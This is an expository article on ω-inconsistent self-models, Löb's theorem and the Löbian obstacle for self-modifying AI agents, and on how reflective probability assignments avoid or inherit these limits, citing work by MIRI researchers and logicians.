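# Omega-inconsistent self-models: what they mean for reflective AI agents and self-trust

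## What is an ω-inconsistent self-model?

An agent has an ω-inconsistent self-model when its beliefs about its own beliefs do not contradict one another but cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. (Logicians call this sequence ω, or omega.) The flaw turned up in mathematical work on reflective agents, which reason about their own reasoning and may design their own successors. It matters there because such agents need self-trust, which means adopting the judgments that they or their successors will reach, once they learn what those judgments are. If all an agent learns is that tomorrow, after more thought, it will give rain a probability of 0.9, it should give rain 0.9 today.

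The flaw does not require self-reference, so we can introduce it with a simpler agent that has beliefs about a button. We number the days 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. The agent is certain that someone will press the button on some day. It is also certain that nobody will press it on day 0, certain that nobody will press it on day 1, and so on for every numbered day.

No proof from the agent's beliefs can end in "someone presses the button and nobody does", even though the beliefs look contradictory. A proof has finitely many steps, so it uses only finitely many beliefs. Those include only finitely many of the "not on day n" beliefs, so there is a last day that they rule out, and a press on the following day would make every belief used in the proof true. Because those beliefs could all be true together, they do not imply a contradiction.

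To derive the contradiction, the agent would need a rule of inference with infinitely many premises, such as the ω-rule, which lets it infer "every number has F" from "0 has F", "1 has F", "2 has F" and so on through all the numbers. Stern (2018) observes in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* that a single use of this rule makes an ω-inconsistent theory inconsistent outright. Ordinary logic doesn't include the rule, and nobody can work through infinitely many premises one at a time.

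A set of sentences is ω-inconsistent if, for some property F, it implies that some number has F but also implies, for each particular number n, that n does not have F. For the button agent, F is "someone presses the button on day n". Kurt Gödel introduced the notion for his incompleteness theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, he first arrived at incompleteness by thinking about truth, but many philosophers around him in Vienna regarded that concept as suspect, so he wanted a substitute that mentioned only what a system can prove.

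### Peano arithmetic and its extra numbers

The theory of arithmetic explains on what day the press could happen if every day with a number is ruled out.

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual formal theory of the natural numbers. It has symbols for 0, "the next number after", addition and multiplication, and a few axioms that govern them. It also has induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has the property the next number does too, then every number has it. Induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each property that a formula of the language can express.

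A model of PA is any structure in which all the axioms hold. The usual one is the standard model, which contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on. Models with extra elements are called nonstandard models, and the extra elements are called nonstandard numbers. To show that such a model exists, we can add to PA a new name c and the axioms "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 2", and so on. The standard model satisfies any finite number of these axioms if c is a large enough number. By the compactness theorem, a collection of axioms has a model if every finite part of it does, so some model satisfies PA and all the new axioms together. In that model, c is greater than every ordinary number.

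Induction does not rule out nonstandard numbers. Although 0 is an ordinary number, and the next number after an ordinary number is ordinary, no formula of the language expresses "is an ordinary number" in a nonstandard model, so there is no induction axiom to apply.

The button agent's beliefs are all true in a world where the press falls on a nonstandard day. Someone could count backwards from that day forever without reaching day 0 or any other day with an ordinary number.

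The standard example of an ω-inconsistent theory is PA + ¬Con(PA), which is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Con(PA) is the arithmetical sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA", which can be expressed in arithmetic using Gödel's coding, explained below.

- The theory is consistent, assuming that PA is. If adding ¬Con(PA) to PA produced a contradiction, then PA by itself would prove Con(PA). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out: no consistent theory containing enough arithmetic proves its own consistency.
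- For each particular number n, the theory proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Checking whether a given number codes a proof is a mechanical matter, PA can reproduce any such check, and since PA is in fact consistent the check always comes out negative.
- The theory also proves that some number does code a proof of 0 = 1, since that is just its extra axiom.

In any model of PA + ¬Con(PA), the number that "codes a proof of 0 = 1" is nonstandard, so it does not code a proof that anyone could write down. For example, a program that searches through the numbers one by one and halts when it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in PA will run forever. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that this program halts, but also proves, for each particular step, that it has not halted by then.

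Consistency is therefore a weaker guarantee than soundness, which requires everything the theory proves to be true of the standard natural numbers. For theories stated purely in the language of arithmetic, soundness implies ω-consistency, which implies consistency, but neither converse holds. PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but not ω-consistent, and PA plus the false axiom "PA is ω-inconsistent" is ω-consistent but not sound.

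If an ω-inconsistent agent's theory has vocabulary beyond arithmetic, the agent need not be wrong about any sums, primes or computer programs. Suppose the button agent's theory is PA plus a new predicate for "someone presses the button on day x" and the agent's beliefs about those presses. That theory is ω-inconsistent, but it proves nothing new in pure arithmetic, because in any nonstandard model of PA the press can happen on a nonstandard day. The agent's errors can all be in its beliefs about buttons or, in a self-model, about its own probabilities.

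### How a sentence can concern its own probability

For an agent to have beliefs about its own beliefs, its language must be able to refer to sentences. Gödel did this by assigning every formula a code number under a fixed mechanical scheme, now called Gödel numbering, so that claims about formulas become claims about numbers. The code number of a sentence A is written ⌜A⌝. If the agent's language also has a symbol P for the agent's probabilities, then "P(⌜A⌝) < 1" is a sentence in that language, meaning that the agent's probability for A is below 1.

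The diagonal lemma goes further. For any formula A(x) about a number x, there is a sentence D such that the theory proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

That is, D holds exactly when D's own code number has the property A. To construct D, let d be the function that takes the code of a formula with one blank and returns the code of the sentence made by putting that code number in the blank. This operation is mechanical, so arithmetic can express it. Now take the formula A(d(x)), call its code number b, and put b in the blank. The result is the sentence A(d(b)). By the definition of d, d(b) is the code of this sentence, so A(d(b)) is the required D.

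Choose "P(x) < 1" as the formula, and the lemma delivers a sentence G with

G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < 1.

G is true if and only if the agent is less than certain of it. People often describe such a sentence as saying of itself that it is uncertain, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution here, because the lemma shows only that G is provably equivalent to a claim about G's code, not that the two mean the same thing. The arguments need only the equivalence. Any agent that can do arithmetic in a language with the symbol P has a sentence like G.

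The same lemma yields Tarski's theorem, which says that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own language. Suppose such a theory had a formula True(x) for which it proved True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A of its language. By the diagonal lemma, there is a liar sentence L with L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). Putting L for A gives True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, so L holds exactly when it does not, and the theory is inconsistent. This theorem led researchers to try probabilities, because Tarski's argument forces a sentence to be either true or not, whereas a probability can fall in between. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of AI safety, announced a result that uses this difference in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that an assignment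 of probabilities can describe itself almost exactly, which MIRI called a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

### Coherence and the Gaifman condition

What does it take for numbers attached to sentences to count as probabilities? Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, give two conditions, stated relative to a theory such as PA:

- if the theory proves A, then P(A) = 1;
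- if the theory proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

An assignment of numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent if it meets both conditions. The familiar finite laws then follow, such as P(not A) = 1 − P(A) and the rule that provably equivalent sentences get equal probabilities.

We can picture a coherent assignment as a random process that goes through all the sentences of the language in order. At each one, it adds either the sentence or its negation to a list, using the agent's probability for the sentence given everything added so far. The finished list is a complete and consistent description of a possible world, and it contains any given sentence A with probability P(A). So a coherent agent behaves as though it had spread its belief over possible worlds. But those worlds are models of its theory, and the two conditions above do not exclude nonstandard models.

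The button agent, for instance, is coherent. It gives probability 1 to "someone presses the button on some day" and probability 0 to "someone presses the button on day n" for each n. Finitely many zeros add up to zero, so it also gives probability 0 to a press within the first million days. The finite laws don't require it to add up infinitely many zeros.

Under a further requirement, the Gaifman condition, the probability of "all n have F" must equal the limit of the probabilities of "0 to n all have F" as n grows. For example, an agent is about to watch an endless series of coin tosses, numbered from 0. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the coin has two heads and a 50% chance that it is fair. Its probability that toss 0 lands heads is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Its probability that all tosses land heads is 0.625 for tosses 0 and 1, 0.5625 for tosses 0 to 2, and about 0.5005 for tosses 0 to 9.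 These probabilities approach 0.5, so the Gaifman condition requires the agent to give "every toss lands heads" a probability of exactly 0.5.

Coherence alone requires only that the probability of "every toss lands heads" be at most 0.5. An agent could set it to 0.2 and still obey all the finite laws. The missing 0.3 would then go to worlds in which every toss with an ordinary number lands heads and some nonstandard toss lands tails. The size of this gap measures how much probability the agent gives to worlds where the exception lies beyond all the ordinary numbers. For every n, the button agent gives probability 1 to no press on days 0 to n, so the limit is 1. But it gives probability 0 to the button never being pressed, so its gap is 1, the largest possible.

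Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, built the Gaifman condition into their definition of probability. In their framework, every possible world contains only the standard numbers, and worlds differ only in "empirical" matters such as how the tosses land. Mercier and colleagues prove that restricting the worlds in this way already implies the condition. They also prove that imposing the condition on any coherent assignment over the language of arithmetic forces it to give probability 1 to every arithmetical truth and 0 to every falsehood. Roughly, PA settles the simplest sentences correctly, and each additional "for all" or "there exists" then gets the correct value through the limit. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, so no computer can calculate it.

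An agent that satisfies the Gaifman condition can have no uncertainty about mathematics. For example, an agent violates the condition if it gives "PA is inconsistent" a 1% chance while correctly assigning probability 0 to each particular candidate being a proof of 0 = 1. Most people would not call that agent irrational, so violating the condition can't by itself be the defect that threatens self-trust.

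### Three cases

Discussions of ω-inconsistency in reflective agents can conflate three situations that differ a lot in how bad they are.

One kind of ω-inconsistent self-model is a theory whose own theorems are ω-inconsistent. PA + ¬Con(PA) is an artificial example. A more disturbing one comes from a 1985 result by the philosopher Vann McGee, which Stern restates and connects to Löb's theorem, a limit on what a theory can prove about its own reliability. McGee's result applies to theories of basic arithmetic that have a predicate for "is true" and obey four rules. First, if the theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is true. Second, a sentence and its negation are never both true. Third, if an implication and its premise are true, so is its conclusion. Fourth, if every numerical instance of a generalization is true, so is the generalization. All four rules sound obvious,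 but every theory that obeys them is ω-inconsistent. Such a theory proves a certain sentence γ, and therefore also "γ is true", "it is true that γ is true", and so on for each finite number of repetitions. But it also proves that the claim fails for some number of repetitions.

In another case, the agent is certain of an ω-inconsistent set of sentences. Its background theory may be sound, and the flaw lies in the other sentences to which it gives probability 1. Mercier and colleagues describe an example without self-reference, based on a construction due to Solomon Feferman. The construction starts from PA and goes through a list of all arithmetical sentences, adding each one unless what has accumulated so far refutes it, in which case it adds the negation. Every sentence in the resulting set then gets probability 1, and every other sentence gets 0. This assignment is coherent, and a formula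 of arithmetic can define it, so it can't satisfy the Gaifman condition. An assignment whose only values are 0 and 1 can violate that condition only by giving, for some F, probability 1 to "some number has F" and 0 to "n has F" for every particular n. If the list begins with "PA is inconsistent", for example, F can be "codes a proof of 0 = 1".

The mildest case is nonstandard weight, where an assignment gives some probability to nonstandard worlds but does not give probability 1 to every sentence in any ω-inconsistent set. One example mixes 99% of the assignment that matches arithmetical truth with 1% of the Feferman assignment that gives probability 1 to "PA is inconsistent". The mixture violates the Gaifman condition, with a gap of 0.01 for that sentence, but every arithmetical sentence it gives probability 1 is true.

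An agent can put all its weight on nonstandard worlds without being certain of an ω-inconsistent set of sentences. Suppose an agent goes through the arithmetical sentences and tosses a fair coin for each one that PA and the earlier tosses leave open. The chance that all of its infinitely many tosses match the truth is zero, so it gives the standard world no weight. But it is certain only of the theorems of PA, which are true. An agent is certain of an ω-inconsistent set when there is a single property F for which it is certain that some number has F and also certain, of each number in turn, that it does not.

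For agents that assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities, the answer can be yes. Call a probability assignment reflective if, whenever its probability for a sentence lies strictly between two rational numbers, it is certain that it does. An Alignment Forum post, *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, proves that any coherent, reflective assignment over a consistent extension of PA must give probability zero to every set of standard worlds. The proof also exhibits property F. The agent gives probability 1 to a sentence G, but it is certain that its probability for G is less than 1 and, for each ordinary positive integer n, certain that the shortfall is smaller than 1/n.

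## What problem were probabilistic self-models meant to solve?

Researchers at MIRI turned to agents that assign probabilities to their own probabilities because agents that rely on proof had trouble trusting their successors. An AI that can rewrite its own code, or build another AI to take over its work, has to decide whether to trust the result. If it trusts only what it can prove, Löb's theorem (1955) prevents it from trusting a successor that reasons in the same theory, unless it can work out in advance what the successor will do.

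### Löb's theorem

The theorem grew out of a question the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to "PA does not prove this sentence", which is true and unprovable. Henkin asked about a sentence H equivalent to "PA proves this sentence". H could apparently be true or false without contradiction, depending on whether PA proves it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Martin Löb answered Henkin three years later with a much more general result.

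Write ⊢ A for "PA proves A", and □A for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of A in PA". The first is a remark that we make about PA from outside, and the second is a sentence in PA's own language. Löb needed three facts about how they fit together, now called the derivability conditions:

1. If ⊢ A, then ⊢ □A, because PA can verify any actual proof of A. (This is the rule of necessitation.)
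2. ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of "if A, then B" and a proof of A, we get a proof of B by writing one after the other and adding a line.
3. ⊢ □A → □□A. The verification in condition 1 is itself a piece of arithmetic, and PA can prove that it always works.

Löb's theorem is that if ⊢ □A → A, then ⊢ A.

This is surprising, because everything PA proves is true, so "If PA proves A, then A" holds for every arithmetical sentence A. It holds even when A is false, since PA then does not prove A. Yet PA proves the conditional only when it can prove A. The proof runs as follows.

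1. ⊢ □A → A. This is the assumption.
2. ⊢ B ↔ (□B → A), for some sentence B. The diagonal lemma supplies B, which is equivalent to "if PA proves this sentence, then A".
3. ⊢ □(B → (□B → A)), by condition 1 applied to the left-to-right half of line 2.
4. ⊢ □B → □(□B → A), from line 3 by condition 2.
5. ⊢ □B → (□□B → □A), from line 4 by condition 2 again.
6. ⊢ □B → □□B, by condition 3.
7. ⊢ □B → □A, from lines 5 and 6.
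8. ⊢ □B → A, from lines 7 and 1.
9. ⊢ B, because line 8 is the right-hand side of line 2.
10. ⊢ □B, from line 9 by condition 1.
11. ⊢ A, from lines 8 and 10.

Löb's theorem settles Henkin's question. His sentence H satisfies ⊢ □H → H by construction, so PA proves H, and H is true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also follows. If A is "0 = 1", then □A → A is equivalent to Con(PA), so PA can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1.

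Nonstandard numbers explain why PA can't prove the harmless conditionals □A → A. Let A be any sentence that PA does not prove. Then PA + ¬A is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem it does not prove its own consistency. So it has a model in which some number codes a proof of a contradiction from PA + ¬A, and hence some number codes a proof of A from PA. The number coding the proof of A is nonstandard, because PA does not prove A. Since A is false in this model, □A → A is false there too. The model is also a model of PA, so PA cannot prove □A → A.

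All of this applies beyond PA, because Löb's theorem holds for any theory T that extends PA with axioms a computer could list, with □ now standing for provability in T.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying AI in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, which approve similar agents in turn, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most straightforward way to formalize such an agent runs into Löb's theorem, and they called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

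Suppose a program controls a nuclear reactor, and its goal G is that the reactor never melts down. The program performs an action only if a theory T proves that the action leads to G. Somebody offers it a faster successor with the same goal, theory and rule for acting. Handing over the reactor is itself an action, so the program needs a proof in T that the handover leads to G.

If the controller could predict each of the successor's actions, it could check them one by one and would not need to trust anything. But a successor is usually worth building because it will find actions that its builder would not have found. MIRI's *New report*, which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, gives their name for this, the Vingean principle: an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. So the controller has to reason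 about the successor in general terms, perhaps like this:

- The successor will perform an action only if T proves that the action leads to G.
- Whatever T proves is true.
- Therefore every action that the successor performs will lead to G.

The controller can establish the first claim by reading the successor's code. For the second, it must prove, for each action b, "if T proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G". This statement has the form □A → A. Suppose b is pulling out all the control rods and leaving them out. If T proves the conditional for this b, then by Löb's theorem T also proves that b leads to G, and the controller's rule lets it pull out the rods. A controller that could prove the conditional in T for every action could therefore "prove" every action safe, so its proofs would not show which actions are actually safe.

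The successor is no more dangerous than the original. Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that the handover is fine. The controller can't, because it would have to prove in T that T is sound.

The same problem can arise without a successor. In *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, Paul Christiano imagines an AI that could save energy by replacing its deduction engine, the part that proves things, with a program that evaluates statements more or less at random. The AI needs a reason to keep the engine. A commenter replied that the AI can deduce that random decisions turn out badly, without first proving that its deductions are reliable. The response to this was an example in which the AI must choose between two boxes, one holding a nickel and the other death. The engine can work out which box to open, but the claim that it is worth consulting amounts to "if the engine finds that box A is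 better, then box A is better". By Löb's theorem, an engine that proved this would also prove that box A is better, whatever was in the boxes.

I think the commenter has a point about agents that only compare predicted outcomes. If the AI can predict that a random evaluator will do worse than some fixed standard, and can meet that standard itself with a plan it has already checked, it has a reason to keep the engine. It still lacks a reason that covers conclusions it has not reached yet.

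The obstacle shows that formal proof, the clearest model of *justified* confidence in a successor, breaks down when the successor is as strong a reasoner as its builder, but it does not show that machines cannot improve themselves. People prove useful facts about computer programs every day, although no general method could settle every such question, and a real system might accept new code after testing it. Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real agents will base their behavior entirely on formal proofs. They study proofs because they consider them the best available formal model of reasoning about an agent in general terms. In their view, expected utility maximization, the usual model of rational choice, does not capture the Vingean principle.

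### How trust runs out

Löb's theorem prevents T from proving its own soundness, but an easy way around this is to prove T's soundness in a stronger theory.

Let T₀ be a sound theory that is just strong enough for running the reactor. Let T₁ be T₀ together with every sentence of the form "if T₀ proves A, then A". Let T₂ be T₁ together with every sentence of the form "if T₁ proves A, then A", and so on. All these theories are sound, since each step adds only truths. A controller that uses T₁ can complete the argument from the last section for a successor that uses T₀.

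The drawback is that each successor is weaker. For example, T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, but T₀ does not. If the first controller uses T₃, it can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The controller that uses T₀ cannot approve another of its own strength, and by assumption nothing weaker can do the job. Starting from Tₙ therefore allows n successors. With n = 52 and one upgrade a week, the upgrades stop after a year.

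A bigger starting theory doesn't remove the limit. If the first controller uses all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on at once, this combined theory justifies trust in each Tₖ, so the controller can choose a successor that uses Tₖ for any k. But it has to choose a particular k, and after that only k more handovers are possible, which is a finite number however large k is.

It would be odd for a self-improving AI to lose mathematical strength with each improvement. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, a post by Fallenstein, takes its goal from a talk by Yudkowsky: an AI should be able to replace itself with a better one "that believes in as much mathematics as the original AI". Fallenstein tested an idea on a toy version of the problem, but had to replace the proof after a reader found a mistake in it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods of avoiding the obstacle, but said that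 these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. They called their extension to agents with probabilities "very crude" and left open how a self-modifying agent of that kind should make decisions.

### Would 99% confidence be enough?

People usually claim only that most of their beliefs are true, and that seems to be enough for them to keep their beliefs. Perhaps Löb's theorem is a problem only for agents that are certain of their own reliability, and an agent that was 99% confident would avoid it.

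Christiano's post tries to make this precise. Let X be an algorithm that gives probabilities to statements. For a statement A, a time t and a probability p, consider two claims:

- S₁: at time t, X gives A probability p.
- S₂: at time t, X gives A probability p, and A is true.

X believes itself to be well calibrated about A if, for every p, its probability for S₂ is exactly p times its probability for S₁. A weather forecaster with this belief expects rain 70% of the times she forecasts a 70% chance of it.

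At p = 1, X must give S₁ and S₂ equal probability, so X is certain that if it is certain of A at time t, then A is true. Christiano thought that if t leaves X enough time to go through Löb's argument, X will end up certain of A, whatever A is. He then asked what would happen if X's probability for S₂ only had to be between p − 0.01 and p + 0.01 times its probability for S₁. The post doesn't answer this, but a comment below it suggests that never believing anything with probability 1 may be enough to avoid the problem.

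This slack isn't enough if X has to be calibrated about every sentence in this way. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence W equivalent to "at time t, X gives W a probability below 0.5". If p is 0.3 and X gives W that probability at time t, then W is true. S₁ and S₂ are therefore equivalent, and X must give them the same probability. But even with the slack, S₂ can have at most 0.31 times the probability of S₁, so both must have probability zero. This means X is certain that it will not give W probability 0.3. The same argument works for every other p below 0.5. If p is 0.5 or more, W is false and S₂ is impossible, but calibration requires S₂ to have at least 0.49 times the probability of S₁, so S₁ must again have probability zero.

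X is then certain, for each particular probability, that it will not assign that probability to W. If X reports its probabilities in whole percentages, this is a contradiction, because X knows that it will report one of 101 numbers. If X can report any fraction, it avoids contradiction but ends up like the button agent, certain that it will settle on some fraction and certain, for each fraction, that it will settle on a different one. A wider margin would not help, because the argument holds for any margin smaller than 0.5.

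Allowing X to be slightly wrong about whether its beliefs are true doesn't remove the problem W creates, because S₁ still concerns the *exact* probability that X will give to W, and the problem depends on that exactness.

### The hopes of 2013

Christiano later proposed making the agent's knowledge of its own probabilities less exact. Yudkowsky announced the idea in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) and illustrated it with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%."

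The statement is true just when the agent's probability for it is under 0.3, so an agent that knows its own probabilities exactly has no good answer. If it gives the statement 29%, it knows that the statement is true and should be sure of it. If it gives the statement 30%, it knows that the statement is false. Christiano's agent gives the statement 30%. It thinks there is about a 30% chance that its probability is slightly under 0.3 and about a 70% chance that it is slightly over, so 30% is the right answer. The agent is certain that its probability is above 0.2999 and below 0.30001, but it can't tell how that probability compares with 0.3 itself.

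In general, the agent satisfies the outer reflection principle, so it is reflective in the sense already defined. The announcement adds a principle in the other direction. If the agent gives any positive probability to the claim that its probability for a sentence lies between a and b inclusive, then that probability does lie between a and b inclusive. The agent is therefore never badly wrong about what it believes.

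The result came out of a week-long workshop. Christiano came with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some assignment matches its own description of itself. According to Yudkowsky, the group spent the week proving that one version after another either could not work or would not help with self-modifying AI, then found one that looked promising a day after the workshop was due to end.

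A reader of the draft then noticed that its main theorem was trivial as printed. It covered only sentences without the symbol P, so an assignment that gave each of them probability 0 or 1 would satisfy it. The printed statement was missing a prime mark, and the proof also covered sentences with P. An assignment with only the values 0 and 1 fails for those sentences. Take a sentence G equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 0.5". If the agent gives G probability 0, it is certain that G's probability is below 0.5, and so certain that G is true. If it gives G probability 1, it is certain that G's probability is above 0.5, and so certain that G is false.

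This looked like a way past the obstacle. In the extract that MIRI published, Christiano and colleagues were dissatisfied with the standard responses to Tarski's theorem. The most popular one defines truth for a language only in a richer language, whose own truth must be defined in a still richer one. This is the same kind of hierarchy as T₀, T₁, T₂, where an agent loses strength at each step down. An agent whose language contained its own probabilities might not need a hierarchy. It could perhaps hold its successor's judgments to the same standard as its own while giving up very little, since most interesting claims about the world have intermediate probabilities.

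Yudkowsky wrote that the result did not resolve the Löbian obstacle, and that two things were missing. The first was a version of the theory that a computer could follow, because the fixed-point theorem shows that a suitable assignment exists but not how to calculate it. The second was a worked example of an agent using the theory to modify itself.

### Löb's theorem for probabilities

Within weeks of the announcement, people asked whether Löb's theorem comes back when "T proves A" is replaced by "the agent's probability for A is high". In the natural probabilistic version, an agent that proves "if my probability for A is at least 90%, then A" would already prove A. We can check whether this holds by putting probabilities into the three derivability conditions.

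The first two conditions have straightforward probabilistic versions. For condition 1, the agent can prove that its probability for any theorem is as close to 1 as we like. For condition 2, the uncertainties in an inference add up: if the agent is at least 99% sure that A implies B, and at least 98% sure of A, it is at least 97% sure of B. The outcome therefore depends on condition 3, the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs.

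Suppose first that this knowledge is exact, so that whenever the agent's probability for a sentence is at least 95%, it is practically certain that it is at least 95%. Suppose also that it proves "if my probability for A is at least 90%, then A". Let L be equivalent to "if my probability for L is at least 95%, then A". The agent can reason as follows:

- Say my probability for L is at least 95%. I am at least 99% sure that L implies "if my probability for L is at least 95%, then A", so I am at least 94% sure of that conditional.
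- I am also at least 99% sure that my probability for L is at least 95%. So I am at least 93% sure of A.
- That is more than 90%, so A is true.

The agent has now proved that if its probability for L is at least 95%, then A. That statement is L itself, so L is a theorem, the agent's probability for L is at least 95%, and A follows. Lowering the standard from proof to 90% confidence doesn't change the result, and neither would lowering it much further, as long as the agent's knowledge of its own probabilities stayed exact.

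Christiano's approach blurs that knowledge slightly. When the agent's probability for a sentence is at least 96%, the agent is practically certain that the probability is at least 95%, but when the probability is exactly 95%, it need not be. The same reasoning then proves only that A is true if the agent's probability for L is at least 96%. To prove L, the agent would need to show that A is true if that probability is at least 95%. A smaller blur narrows the gap between the two figures, but the proof fails with any blur at all.

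No other proof can succeed either. Let A be "0 = 1". The agent can prove that 0 ≠ 1, so it can prove that its probability for "0 ≠ 1" is above 99%. If it also knows that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that its probability for "0 = 1" is below 1%. It can then prove "if my probability for 0 = 1 is at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because it can disprove the first half. If Löb's theorem held here, the agent would prove 0 = 1. So a consistent agent that knows this much about its own coherence must have blurred self-knowledge.

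The probabilistic agent can prove that it has almost no confidence in 0 = 1. This is an advantage over proof-based agents, because PA cannot prove that it does not prove 0 = 1.

Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability, also changes status when it is restated in terms of probability. The new version is equivalent to "my probability for this sentence is above 50%". Under the reflection principle, the agent can assign it probability 1 or probability 0, because the sentence is true if the agent assigns 1 and false if it assigns 0. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a 2014 post, began as an attempt to prove a probabilistic Löb's theorem that would help analyze such sentences.

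But the failure of Löb's theorem does not let the agent trust all its confident beliefs outright. Suppose it could prove, for every sentence A, "if my probability for A is at least 99%, then A". Let A be equivalent to "my probability for A is below 99%". If the agent's probability for A were at least 99%, A would be true, so the probability would be below 99%. The agent can therefore prove that the probability is below 99%, and so prove A. It can then also prove that its probability for A is above 99%, which is a contradiction. This argument does not use condition 3, so blurring does not prevent the contradiction. To trust itself about every sentence, the agent needs a weaker principle than "whatever I am nearly sure of is true".

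Part of Löb's theorem may also still hold, so that A must be true whenever the agent can prove "if my probability for A is above zero, then A". The example of 0 = 1 does not rule this out, because the reflection principle makes the agent certain that its probability for 0 = 1 is below any positive fraction we name, such as 1% or one in a million, but not that it is zero.

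## Why does a probability assignment that describes itself become ω-inconsistent?

A probabilistic agent avoids Löb's theorem because its knowledge of its own probabilities is imprecise. But an agent that satisfies the outer reflection principle knows each of its probabilities to any precision short of perfect, so its remaining uncertainty must be greater than zero and smaller than every positive fraction. No ordinary number is that small, so some of the agent's beliefs about itself can be true only in worlds with nonstandard numbers.

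### The outer reflection principle

Start with a consistent theory that includes arithmetic, such as PA, and add the symbol P to its language. Write P(A) for the probability that the agent actually gives to A, and P(⌜A⌝) for the expression in the agent's own language that is meant to stand for that probability. The outer reflection principle is that, for every sentence A of the extended language and all rational numbers a and b,

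if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P(⌜A⌝) < b) = 1.

The bounds can lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so an agent that gives A probability 1 is certain that its probability for A is between 0.999 and 2.

In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) explains that exact introspection, meaning exact knowledge of one's own degrees of belief, conflicts with the laws of probability. She gives an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and Alice can't pretend. She will get the promotion exactly if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2. If Alice knows this and has exact introspection, no degree of belief is consistent, just as with Yudkowsky's 30% sentence. Under the outer reflection principle, Alice can settle on exactly 0.5, because she then knows only that her degree of belief is very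 close to 0.5.

Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, argues against avoiding the problem by banning sentences about their own probabilities, because the ban would leave us unable to express too much else. For example, a language has to generalize over sentences to express "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure of something". The natural way to allow this is to treat probability as a predicate of sentences, and once the language also contains arithmetic, the diagonal lemma yields self-referential sentences. People can also produce such sentences by accident. Suppose that Smith, a candidate for prime minister, says that he doesn't have high credence in anything that the next prime minister says today. If Smith wins, his remark applies to itself.

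### Why a reflective assignment exists

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász proved that some coherent assignment satisfies the principle. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem due to Shizuo Kakutani, and a single sentence is enough to show the idea. Let H be a sentence with

H ↔ P(⌜H⌝) < 1/2.

For any coherent assignment Q, we can look for a second assignment that describes Q correctly when the symbol P stands for Q. If Q gives H probability 0.4, the second assignment must give probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜H⌝) is between 0.39 and 0.41, and therefore to H. If Q gives H probability 0.6, the second assignment must give H probability 0. If Q gives H probability exactly 0.5, the second assignment only has to give probability 1 to P(⌜H⌝) being close to 0.5, so it can give H any probability from 0 to 1.

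The graph of the second assignment's probability for H against Q's stays at 1 until Q's probability reaches 0.5, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. Since the graph has no breaks, it must cross the diagonal line on which the two probabilities are equal, and it does so at 0.5. Exact introspection would remove the vertical part, because an assignment that gave probability 1 to Q's value being exactly 0.5 would have to give H probability 0. The graph would then jump from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal.

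The full proof treats all the sentences at once.

1. Treat each coherent assignment as a point with one coordinate per sentence. These points form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two coherent assignments is coherent. The set is also compact, so every infinite sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to a coherent assignment.
2. For each assignment Q, let D(Q) be the set of assignments that describe Q correctly. They give probability 1 to "a < P(⌜A⌝) < b" whenever a < Q(A) < b.
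3. D(Q) is never empty. Take a model of the original theory and let the symbol P stand for Q in it. The assignment that gives 1 to everything true in that model, and 0 to everything else, describes Q correctly.
4. D(Q) is convex, because a mixture of two assignments is certain of whatever they are both certain of.
5. Correct description survives limits. Suppose Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on converge to Q, and that assignments R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, which describe them correctly, converge to R. If a < Q(A) < b, then a < Qₙ(A) < b for all large enough n. For those n, Rₙ is certain that P(⌜A⌝) lies between a and b, so R is certain of it too.
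6. Kakutani's theorem says that under these conditions some Q belongs to its own D(Q). That Q describes itself correctly, which is the outer reflection principle.

If the original theory is PA, the model in step 3 can be the standard one. So an agent can describe *another* agent's probabilities to any precision, in this sense, while believing only things that are true of the ordinary natural numbers. The ω-inconsistency arises when an agent has to describe its own probabilities this way.

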